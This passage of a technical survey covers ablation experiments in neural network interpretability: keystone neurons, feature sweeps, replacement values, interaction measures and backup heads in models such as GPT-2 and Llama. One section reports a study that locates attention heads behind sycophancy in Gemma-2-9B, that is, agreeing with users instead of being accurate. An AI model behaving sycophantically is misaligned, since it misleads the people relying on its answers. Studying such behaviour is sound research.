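Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found an extreme case of early collapse. They counted each row or column of the attention and MLP weight matrices as a neuron, which gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 1.25 million. They recorded activations while the model answered four prompts: a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. Within each matrix, they selected the neurons whose average absolute activation was among the highest on all four prompts. They then zeroed increasing shares of these neurons. They called the small set whose removal made the model fail "keystone neurons".

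In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set has 90 neurons. The table compares removing them with removing random neurons. The scores are percentages on MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (word problems in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming), and the last column is perplexity on web text.

| Neurons zeroed | Share of all | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity |
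|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone | 0.0072% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random | 0.0072% | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 | 11.8 |
| 14,272 random | 1% | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 random | 3% | 21.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 142 |
| 100,800 random | 7% | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,647 |
| 144,064 random | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

Random removal took about 1,600 times as many neurons to bring all four scores to zero. Some of that damage may come from losing keystone neurons. A random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of including even one of them, but a random tenth of the model includes about nine. The first steps of a sweep should be small, because a first step of 10% would remove more than 100,000 neurons and would not show that 90 were enough.

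Large weights do not explain the result. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights left Llama at 67.6% on MMLU and 29.5% on MATH500. The contrast with removing the keystone set was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where removing the large-weight neurons lowered the MATH500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. Across all 19 models that Ji and colleagues tested, removing the keystone set reduced all four scores to zero. The sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

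It is less clear which abilities the models lost. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score of 0 suggests that the model had stopped producing answers the scoring could recognize. Removing 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B also gave four scores of 0, but the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rose from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after removing 126 random neurons. The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to write a usable answer, but it does not show that they hold the model's knowledge of mathematics or programming.

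In an early cumulative ablation study, as Amjad and colleagues summarize it, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers that generalized well were robust to the removal of growing sets of neurons, and that a neuron's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much harm removing it did. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by how much information their output gave about the image's class. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. This method removed mostly first-layer neurons, which all later layers depended on, because scores were higher in deeper layers. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the least informative neurons generally did less harm than removing random ones. Michel and colleagues (2019) ablated attention heads in transformers. The keystone result has since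 shown that a network can tolerate the loss of thousands of random neurons and still fail without a few particular ones. Comparing layers remains difficult, as the layer-matched controls of Eswar and colleagues showed.

### Two sweeps over autoencoder features

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found that the effect barely changed as more name features were zeroed. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of IOI prompts that used 16 names. Each name had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the repeated name. Zeroing the most selective of these features together gave the following results.

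| Features zeroed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Right answers | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. It may have, but the design would produce a nearly flat curve anyway. Zeroing one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and hardly changed other prompts. When the answer is "Mary", removing 15 name features therefore removes about one that matters. If all 16 names are equally common and every feature has the same effect, the average should fall by

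0.67 × 15/16 ≈ 0.63,

which is far too little to overturn a lead of 3.71. The measured fall was 0.38. The set size rose to 15, but the number of relevant features removed on any one prompt stayed near one. The 15 features also account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, against 99.7% for the whole autoencoder, so most of the signal remained in place. Munigety reports no random sets for this sweep.

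In the other sweep, the curve depended on how the autoencoder divided the activations. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) ran video clips through DINOv2, an image model, and trained several kinds of autoencoder on its outputs, each with 6,144 features. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to each autoencoder's features to identify which of 174 actions a clip showed, then zeroed the features with the largest classifier weights without refitting the classifier. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for three of the autoencoders. Training pushed the "temporal" one to keep the same features active from one frame to the next, and the "raster" one to keep them active across neighbouring patches of the image.

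| Autoencoder | None zeroed | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 500 | Random 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.1 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| Temporal | 20.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Raster | 19.3 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 14.9 |

With the temporal autoencoder, removing ten features lowered performance by 9.3 percentage points, while removing ten random ones did not lower it. With the raster autoencoder, removing the first ten features lowered performance by only 1.5 points, but the drop kept growing as more were removed and reached 10.8 points at 500. Both tests used the same clips and image model. How concentrated a function appears can therefore depend on how the researcher has divided the network into components.

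The temporal curve also partly recovers between 10 and 100 features. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such recoveries to the mix of features with positive and negative weights: once the ten strongest are gone, some of the remaining features push the classifier towards wrong actions, and removing those helps. The features went directly into a fixed linear classifier, so no later layers could have adapted. This also means that the sweep measures what the classifier relied on and does not show what DINOv2 itself uses. The 9.3-point figure is probably at the high end, since Dokme and Vishwanath ran this test on the version of each autoencoder that was most sensitive to ablation.

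### A few known heads against a whole community

Researchers often identify a few heads that visibly perform a task, then test how much the task depends on them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) compared such a group with a much larger set around it on a copying task. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and the copying gain was the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the repeat. In GPT-2 small, this gain was 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40.

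Induction heads copy by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In each of six models, Wang picked the five heads with the strongest attention of this kind. Wang built larger sets from the weights alone by calculating how closely the directions in which each head writes to the residual stream align with the directions that later heads read, linking heads with unusually strong alignment, and clustering the linked heads into communities. Wang mean-ablated the community that contained most or all of the five induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the copying gain that each ablation destroyed. Each control value is the median result for five random sets as large as the community.

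| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

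The five induction heads accounted for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, and the whole communities for nearly all of it. The results are clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where ablating random sets had almost no effect. In GPT-2 large, the figure exceeded 100%, which means that the repeated block became harder to predict than the random one. The loss on ordinary text also rose by 4.8, so this ablation did extensive general damage. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because ablating random sets did nearly as much harm as ablating the community.

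The effect does not grow smoothly between five heads and the full community. In GPT-2 small, Wang set aside the five induction heads and head 4.11, which attends to the previous token. Ablating the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5% of the gain, and ablating head 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, so adding head 4.11 to the other 24 increased the effect by 59 percentage points. The effects of five random sets of 24 heads also varied widely. The median was 5.6%, but one set destroyed 36.1% of the gain, more than the 24 community heads did. With only one random set as the control, Wang could have concluded that the community heads mattered either more or less than random ones.

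The two controls for Pythia-2.8B appear to conflict because the community is so large. It contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the 32 heads in each of 17 layers. If the community has 20 heads in a layer, for example, a layer-matched control also needs 20 heads from that layer, but only 12 lie outside the community, so the other 8 must come from the community itself. Over the whole model, this put 222 community heads into the layer-matched control, so its effect of 90.5% comes from a set that includes half of the community.

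The control matched by size alone avoids this overlap by drawing all 443 heads from the 581 outside the community. Removing about three quarters of the heads outside the community destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, which is strong evidence that copying hardly depends on them. It also suggests that the 222 community heads, not the 221 other heads, caused most of the damage in the layer-matched control. But this control ignores layers, so it cannot rule out that removing so many heads from those layers would do harm whichever heads they were. No random set could test that in this model, because those layers have too few other heads.

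Copying declines much more gradually when neurons are ablated instead of heads. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how closely their outputs align with what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 100 removed 0.6% of the copying gain, the top 300 removed 3.4%, and the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for random sets of 1,000. The ranking found neurons that matter, but their effect is spread across hundreds of them, whereas five heads account for most of the gain.

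### Damage from the replacement values

Each ablated component also receives a replacement value, and the errors from these values accumulate. Suppose k components each write a number along the same direction of the residual stream. Each number has average μ and variance σ², and they vary independently. The expected squared error in their sum is

- kσ² under mean ablation;
- 2kσ² under resample ablation, if each value comes from a different unrelated input;
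- kσ² + k²μ² under zero ablation.

Zero ablation is nearly as mild as mean ablation for a single component but by far the most disruptive method for a large set, unless the components' averages have different signs and cancel. Mean ablation removes the variation that carried information about the input. Resampling removes it too and adds the same amount of irrelevant variation. Zero ablation removes both this variation and the k averages. If the averages all shift the sum in the same direction, the error from removing them grows with the square of k. If σ is 1 and μ is 0.5, the errors from mean ablation, resampling and zero ablation are 1, 2 and 1.25 for one component, and 100, 200 and 2,600 for 100 components.

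Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the replacement value matters in real models. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons (single numbers within the heads' outputs) in steps of 10% until none were left. Besides zero and mean ablation, they tried peak ablation, which replaces each activation with the neuron's most common value, the tallest bar in a histogram of its activations. For resampling in language models, they took values from runs on random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. The table gives next-token accuracy and loss for Mistral 7B, which are 60.1% and 1.89 before ablation.

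| Replacement | Accuracy, 50% ablated | Loss, 50% ablated | Accuracy, 90% ablated | Loss, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3% | 2.35 | 11.7% | 6.45 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 2.43 | 10.8% | 6.87 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 2.49 | 9.5% | 6.75 |
| Resampled, random characters | 27.0% | 4.52 | 1.0% | 12.71 |
| Resampled, random tokens | 26.1% | 4.71 | 7.4% | 7.25 |
| Resampled, generated text | 17.9% | 5.88 | 4.1% | 10.80 |

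None of these replacements depends on the current input, so they all delete the same information. Any difference between their effects must come from the replacement values themselves, a harm that Li and Janson call spoofing. With half of the neurons ablated, peak ablation raised the loss by 0.46 and resampling from generated text raised it by 3.99. At least 3.53 of that 3.99, or 88%, therefore came from unsuitable values rather than from losing what the neurons contributed. An experimenter who used only resampling would greatly overestimate how much Mistral needs these neurons.

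Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results because most attention neurons have activations centred near zero, which makes μ small. The best ablation method varies between models. In a vision transformer with half of its attention neurons ablated, accuracy was about 48% with each of these three methods and 39% with resampling from random pixels. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, peak ablation gave the lowest loss at 50% ablation, but resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss at 90%.

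The remedy that Li and Janson propose for spoofing, which they call optimal ablation, sets a component A to the constant a that minimizes

average over inputs x of L(output on x with A set to a, intact output on x),

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average, so the result is a lower bound. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the bound was 33% of the harm measured by mean ablation, 18% of that measured by resampling and 11% of that measured by zero ablation.

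Li and Janson also searched for the 1,000 connections between components that best preserved GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI while they ablated all the others. With optimal constants, the KL divergence from the intact model was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. However, a cumulative sweep with this method takes a lot of computation. The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so the experimenter has to fit the constants again for every set.

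In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues set the keystone neurons to their average activation over a response, or to their activation at its first token, and all four scores stayed at 0. Losing their average activation therefore cannot explain the whole collapse. The activations of keystone neurons vary little relative to their size, but that variation can still be large in absolute terms. Mean ablation removes more variation from a neuron that averages 100 and typically varies by 10 than from one that averages 0 and varies by 1. Ji and colleagues did not fit the constants to minimize the damage, so unsuitable values may still account for part of the collapse.

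## Why joint effects are not the sum of separate effects

The effect of ablating a component depends on which other components are also ablated. In Wang's copying test, ablating head 4.11 did far more damage once 24 other heads were gone than it did alone. The difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction. Its sign can suggest how components work together, but this evidence is weaker than some studies assume, because the choice of measure can produce the same difference.

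### Two components

Let L(A) be the amount by which ablating A lowers some measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, and let L(A, B) be the amount by which ablating both A and B lowers it. The interaction is

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

L(A, B) − L(B) is the effect of ablating A after B has been ablated, so the interaction is also how much ablating B first changes A's effect. In the four networks below, A and B each output 1, and ablating either one sets its output to 0.

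| Network | Output | L(A) | L(B) | L(A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its share | A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either suffices | A + B − AB | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed | AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both must agree | 1 − \|A − B\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

As in the earlier example of two heads, removing one unit at a time misses the loss from removing both if either unit suffices. If the network needs both units, adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice. If the two units must agree, removing one creates a mismatch and removing the other as well removes the mismatch, so the joint effect is smaller than either separate effect.

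Substitutes therefore produce a positive interaction, and mutual dependence produces a negative one. Confusingly, several studies call a negative interaction "redundancy" because the two effects overlap. In the network that needs both units, a second ablation is redundant after the first, but neither unit can replace the other.

### Larger sets

For more than two components, the Möbius decomposition (a form of inclusion-exclusion) assigns one term to every subset T of the ablated set S:

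I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · L(R),

L(S) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S.

For a single component, I(T) is just its separate effect. For three components,

I(A, B, C) = L(A, B, C) − L(A, B) − L(A, C) − L(B, C) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C).

Suppose a network works as long as any one of three units remains. Ablating one or two has no effect and ablating all three lowers performance by 1, so the single and pair terms are all 0 and the triple term is 1. Testing every pair would reveal no effect. Now suppose the network needs all three units. Every ablation lowers performance by 1, so each single term is 1, each pair term is −1, and the triple term is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The triple term is +1 in both networks, so beyond pairs the sign of a term no longer distinguishes substitutes from units that depend on each other.

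A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Of these, n contain only one component, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 − n interactions. The last two rows of the table below correspond to the IOI circuit and to all the heads of GPT-2 small.

| Components | Pairs | Interactions of all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 26 | 325 | 67,108,837 |
| 144 | 10,296 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

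Nobody can measure all of these interactions in a real model, but some of their sums are easy to measure. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that the change in a component's effect after the removal of a set S equals the sum of all interactions that link the component to members of S. Measuring the component's effect with S present and again with S removed therefore gives this sum. When any one of three units A, B and C suffices, C's effect is 0 in the intact network and 1 once A and B are removed. The difference of 1 is I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C) = 0 + 0 + 1. The sum does not show which members of S are responsible, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

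Another approach is to search only where interactions are likely. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports that when many parts of a language model's input interact, smaller subsets of those parts usually interact too. Its method uses this pattern to reduce the number of model runs, and it also finds interactions between attention heads. Three perfect substitutes are an exception, because they interact as a group but no pair of them does.

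Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. If a network needs both of two heads on half the prompts, and either head is enough on the other half, the average interaction is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, even though the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects on every prompt. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore estimates substitution and combination separately for the 45 pairs in a ten-head version of the IOI circuit. Heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 had very weak effects on their own but contributed substantially in pairs.

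### Interactions within a single ablation

Even a single ablation involves interactions, because the rest of the network keeps running on the original input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves this for activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value on a chosen second prompt. Let M be the component's output, and let B be everything that reaches later layers without passing through it, such as the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Write M′ and B′ for their values on the second prompt. An experimenter can run two tests:

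- Removal runs the model on the original prompt but inserts M′. The effect is y(M, B) − y(M′, B).
- Restoration runs the model on the second prompt but inserts M. The effect is y(M, B′) − y(M′, B′).

Removal and restoration are both meant to measure what M contributes, but restoration minus removal equals the interaction I(M, B). The paper writes this quantity with the opposite sign. Suppose y = M × B, where M and B are both 2 on the original prompt and 1 on the second. Removal gives 4 − 2 = 2, restoration gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the interaction is −1. If y were M + B, both tests would give 1.

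The size of the interaction follows from a curvature formula. Let δM = M − M′ and δB = B − B′. Then

I(M, B) = −δM · H · δB,

where H contains the second derivatives of y with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. H measures how much the network's response to M changes as B moves. In the product example H is 1, so the interaction is −1 × 1 × 1 = −1. If M moved from 2 to 0 instead, δM would be 2 and the interaction would double to −2.

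The interaction is zero if M or B has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of moving M and B add, as they do when later layers respond linearly throughout the region. A large edit can therefore produce a large interaction but does not guarantee one.

In GPT-2 small, experimenters moved each of six IOI heads from its original value towards its value on a prompt with other names, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the edit. The sign of the interaction depended on the head's role. Restoring name mover head 9.9 alone raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it from the original run lowered the difference by only 0.29. Its contribution matters much less when the rest of the model has the right input. The reverse held for induction head 5.5. Restoring it alone raised the logit difference by only 0.02, while removing it lowered the difference by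 1.08, because its signal is useful only when other heads supply the rest.

The two tests can therefore rank heads very differently. In GPT-2 small, their rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI was 0.15.

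Artificial benchmarks can fail to show interactions between components. Tracr, for example, compiles written programs into transformers, so researchers know the right mechanism in advance. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, which leaves little opportunity for curvature. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 had no measurable interaction on any input.

When an experimenter patches a whole set, these interactions with the rest of the network come on top of the interactions within the set:

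L(S) = sum of restoration effects − sum of interactions with the rest + sum of interactions within S.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives a similar formula for two ablations in different layers. If t₁ and t₂ each run from 0 (no edit) to 1 (complete edit), the interaction is minus the average of ∂²y/∂t₁∂t₂ over the unit square. The interaction depends on how much of the earlier edit's effect reaches the later layer and how strongly the later component's own contribution responds to it. Khemais found no simple rule that predicts the interaction's sign from the two separate effects, and the formula gives little reason to expect one.

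### How the measure can create an interaction

Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference and their effects add exactly. If the intact difference is 3, removing one head leaves 1 and removing both leaves −1, so only the joint ablation makes the answer wrong. Counted in wrong answers, the effect is 0 for removing either head alone and 1 for removing both, as if either head sufficed. If the intact difference is 1, removing either head is enough to make the answer wrong, so all three effects are 1, as if the network needed both heads. The heads work the same way in both cases, and only the intact logit difference changes.

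*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer when an image conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together flipped some answers, and in 85.5% of these cases, ablating any one head alone did not. The paper treats this as a measure of redundancy. However, ablating single heads still lowered the logit margin of the knowledge-based answer by 0.2 to 1.7, and many small contributions that add up would produce the same result.

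Loss is a smooth but nonlinear measure, so separate effects on it need not add up to the joint effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the contribution of each of 50 autoencoder features into two vectors, one along the main direction in which activations vary and one at right angles to it. The two vectors add up exactly to the original contribution, but the effects of removing each one don't add up to the effect of removing both. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the whole contributions raised the loss by a total of 2.68, whereas removing the two parts separately raised it by 0.56 + 2.35 = 2.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 0.83 for the whole contributions and 0.73 for the sum of the parts.

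KL divergence can mislead even when the edits are tiny. For small changes it is proportional to the squared length of the change in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. If two ablations change the logits by u and v, and these changes add exactly, then

length(u + v)² = length(u)² + length(v)² + 2 u·v.

The last term looks like an interaction, although the components do not affect each other. If two components change the logits identically, the joint KL is twice the sum of the separate KLs. If the changes are unrelated, it equals the sum, and if they are equal and opposite, it is zero. For n components whose logit changes add, the joint KL can range from zero to n times the sum of the separate KLs.

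### Measured additivity ratios

Studies often report the additivity ratio, which is the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects. For two components, it equals 1 + I/(sum). If the separate effects are positive and the measure does not distort them, the ratio is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for components that depend on each other.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives examples from GPT-2 small of joint effects that are smaller and larger than the sum of the separate effects, measured in logits. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads, so ablating one of them should leave an S-inhibition head with less to contribute. All 36 pairs of a supplying head and an S-inhibition head had negative interactions, the largest between heads 5.5 and 8.6. In another task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted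 from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should assign more probability to endings above 32. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered performance by 0.37, mean-ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, and mean-ablating both lowered it by 1.11, which suggests that each can perform part of the other's function.

Three other studies found joint effects smaller than the sum:

- *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated selected attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs ("anchors") in medical language models.
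- Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Accordion*, built a language model that can run some of its layers twice, then removed three of the repeats.
- *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) zeroed pairs of heads in a small transformer that identifies sprays of particles produced by top quarks.

The table compares these results. The units differ between studies.

| Components | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
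|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs 1 and 2, GPT-2 small | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Heads 5.5 and 8.6, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| Heads and MLP anchors, AlphaMed-8B | 7.63 | 5.82 | 0.76 |
| Three repeated layers, *Accordion* | 24.65 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| Heads 0.1 and 0.2, jet classifier | 2.24 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Ratios are unreliable when the sum is small. Another medical model, AFM-OpenMed, had an interaction of only 0.12, compared with −1.81 for AlphaMed-8B. Yet its ratio was much further from 1 (1.68, compared with 0.76) because its sum was only 0.18. If either of two units can fully compensate for the loss of the other, ablating just one has no effect, so the sum is zero and the ratio is undefined.

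The jet classifier gave the most surprising result. The harm from zeroing head 0.1 alone was about 1.49, twice the harm from zeroing both it and head 0.2. Removing head 0.2 therefore helped once head 0.1 was gone, as in the network whose units must agree. The paper calls the two heads redundant, and they do produce similar outputs, but if head 0.2 could replace head 0.1, removing head 0.1 alone would have done little harm. Zhang and colleagues interpret their own low ratio more cautiously, noting that a shortfall alone does not show that compensation occurred.

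Khemais tested heads with MLPs in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found mostly modest interactions. For each of five IOI prompt pairs, a search collected up to six heads and MLPs that together carried the answer from one prompt to the other. In the three collections that contained both kinds of component, Khemais zeroed the first head and the first MLP, separately and together. The size of the interaction was 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the summed absolute effects. In the 6.6% case, the joint effect (about 1.66) was smaller than the sum (about 1.77), and in the other two it was larger. Three pairs from a single task are too few to establish what is typical, but they show that the sum of separate effects is sometimes a fair approximation of the joint effect.

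### Six heads and ten heads in a sycophancy study

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of being accurate. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play one of three personalities, which agree out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict, respectively. They then zeroed attention heads and measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' next-token predictions.

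| Heads zeroed | Type of sycophancy | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Warmth | 0.0322 | 0.0057 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Approval | 0.0138 | 0.0023 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Conflict avoidance | 0.0170 | 0.0041 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Warmth | 0.0723 | 0.0696 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Approval | 0.0350 | 0.0519 | 1.48 |
| 10 | Conflict avoidance | 0.0479 | 0.0606 | 1.27 |

For warmth and approval, removing all six heads did about as much as removing one average head. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six compensate for each other almost entirely, and they read the ratios above 1 as a sign that the heads depend on one another. In the simple networks, however, compensation would produce a ratio above 1 and dependence a ratio below 1. If the six heads could readily substitute for one another, removing one would do little, because five would remain, and removing all six would do much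 more than the sum of the separate effects. When Gong and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's name movers together with their known backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum. A head fixed at zero also cannot compensate for anything, so any compensation would have to come from components outside the six, and they would have to offset the loss of six heads much better than the loss of one.

Saturation of the measure probably doesn't explain why the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Zeroing ten heads produced a KL 12 to 22 times as large as zeroing six, so the six-head values were far below the level at which the measure would saturate.

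Serial dependence remains possible for heads in different layers, since a later head may use an earlier head's output. It cannot explain the result for heads 22.10 and 22.11, which are in the same layer and so cannot use each other's output. In the warmth condition, their separate effects summed to 0.019, so at least one head had an effect of 0.0095 or more, yet zeroing both had an effect of only 0.004. Removing one head therefore undid part of the effect of removing the other. Two other pairs that Jain and colleagues classify as "strongly redundant" also had joint effects less than half the sum of their separate effects, which implies the same partial reversal.

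A simpler explanation is that KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If zeroing two heads separately moves the logits in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel when both are zeroed, and the joint KL is small even if the changes add exactly. Additive changes could produce ratios from 0 to 2 for two heads, 0 to 6 for six and 0 to 10 for ten. Every ratio in the study falls within these limits, including the highest for a pair, 1.74. The ratios are therefore compatible with compensation outside the six heads, with serial dependence across layers, or with no interaction in the logits.

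Measuring the signed change in each logit would show whether the effects cancel. To test for compensation, an experimenter could zero the six heads while holding all other components at their outputs from the intact model. If those components normally offset the loss, holding them fixed should make the effect larger.

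## Backup components that take over

Jain and colleagues' sycophancy data are consistent with either compensation or changes that cancel out. The name mover heads of GPT-2 small are a clearer case, because researchers have identified individual heads that respond when the name movers are ablated and have measured the damage when those heads are prevented from responding.

### Finding the backup name movers

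Wang and colleagues found that several heads in the IOI circuit often perform the same function. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated the three they knew of (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads write most of the answer.

To find the heads that had made up the loss, they repeated the test that had first led them to the name movers:

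1. With the name movers ablated, pick one of the remaining heads.
2. Replace its output with its value on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and hold the other heads fixed so that they cannot react.
3. Record the change in the logit difference, which is the head's direct effect.
4. Repeat for every head and compare the results with those from the intact model.

After the knockout, some heads that had contributed only slightly before had the largest effects. Wang and colleagues kept eight heads that belonged to no other group and had effects above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Because the threshold applied to the effect after the knockout, a head could qualify even if its effect had not grown.

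The eight heads do not all behave the same way. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to names and copy them much as name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, and head 11.2 favours the wrong name. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and seems to lower that name's logit.

Gong and colleagues later measured how the direct contributions to the logit difference change when the three name movers are set to zero.

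| Source of the contribution | Intact | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backup heads triple their contribution, but they account for only about half of the recovery. The rest comes from heads outside the group. Some of these lower the score of the right answer in the intact model and lower it less once the name movers are ablated. The final normalization also rescales what remains.

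### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues studied one task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". On each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

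For most prompts and layers, an ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would have done. To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation:

compensation = sum over later layers of (contribution after − contribution before).

In the middle layers, later contributions restored roughly 70% of the loss caused by ablation. For example, if the ablated layer had contributed 1 to the logit, later contributions would rise by about 0.7 in total, and the logit would fall by only about 0.3. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

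The restored 70% comes partly from another attention layer that contributes more after the ablation, and partly from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and now lower it less. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on an example prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more and the other attention layers hardly changed. The MLPs' share of the compensation grows as the ablated layer gets deeper. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct contribution predicted 92% of the variance in compensation, the closest relationship in the model, but almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs. The 70% therefore overstates how much other components take over the lost function.

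The experiment also measures all the heads in a layer together, so it cannot show which heads responded. It also cannot show whether layer 20 replaced the information that layer 18 had supplied or only layer 18's contribution to the logit.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without any form of dropout, so compensation does not require it. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, since comparing two different models cannot rule that out.

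It is unclear why a network trained without dropout would learn to withstand damage it never encounters in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that training sometimes breaks components, so a network with backup components learns better.

### Measuring each head twice

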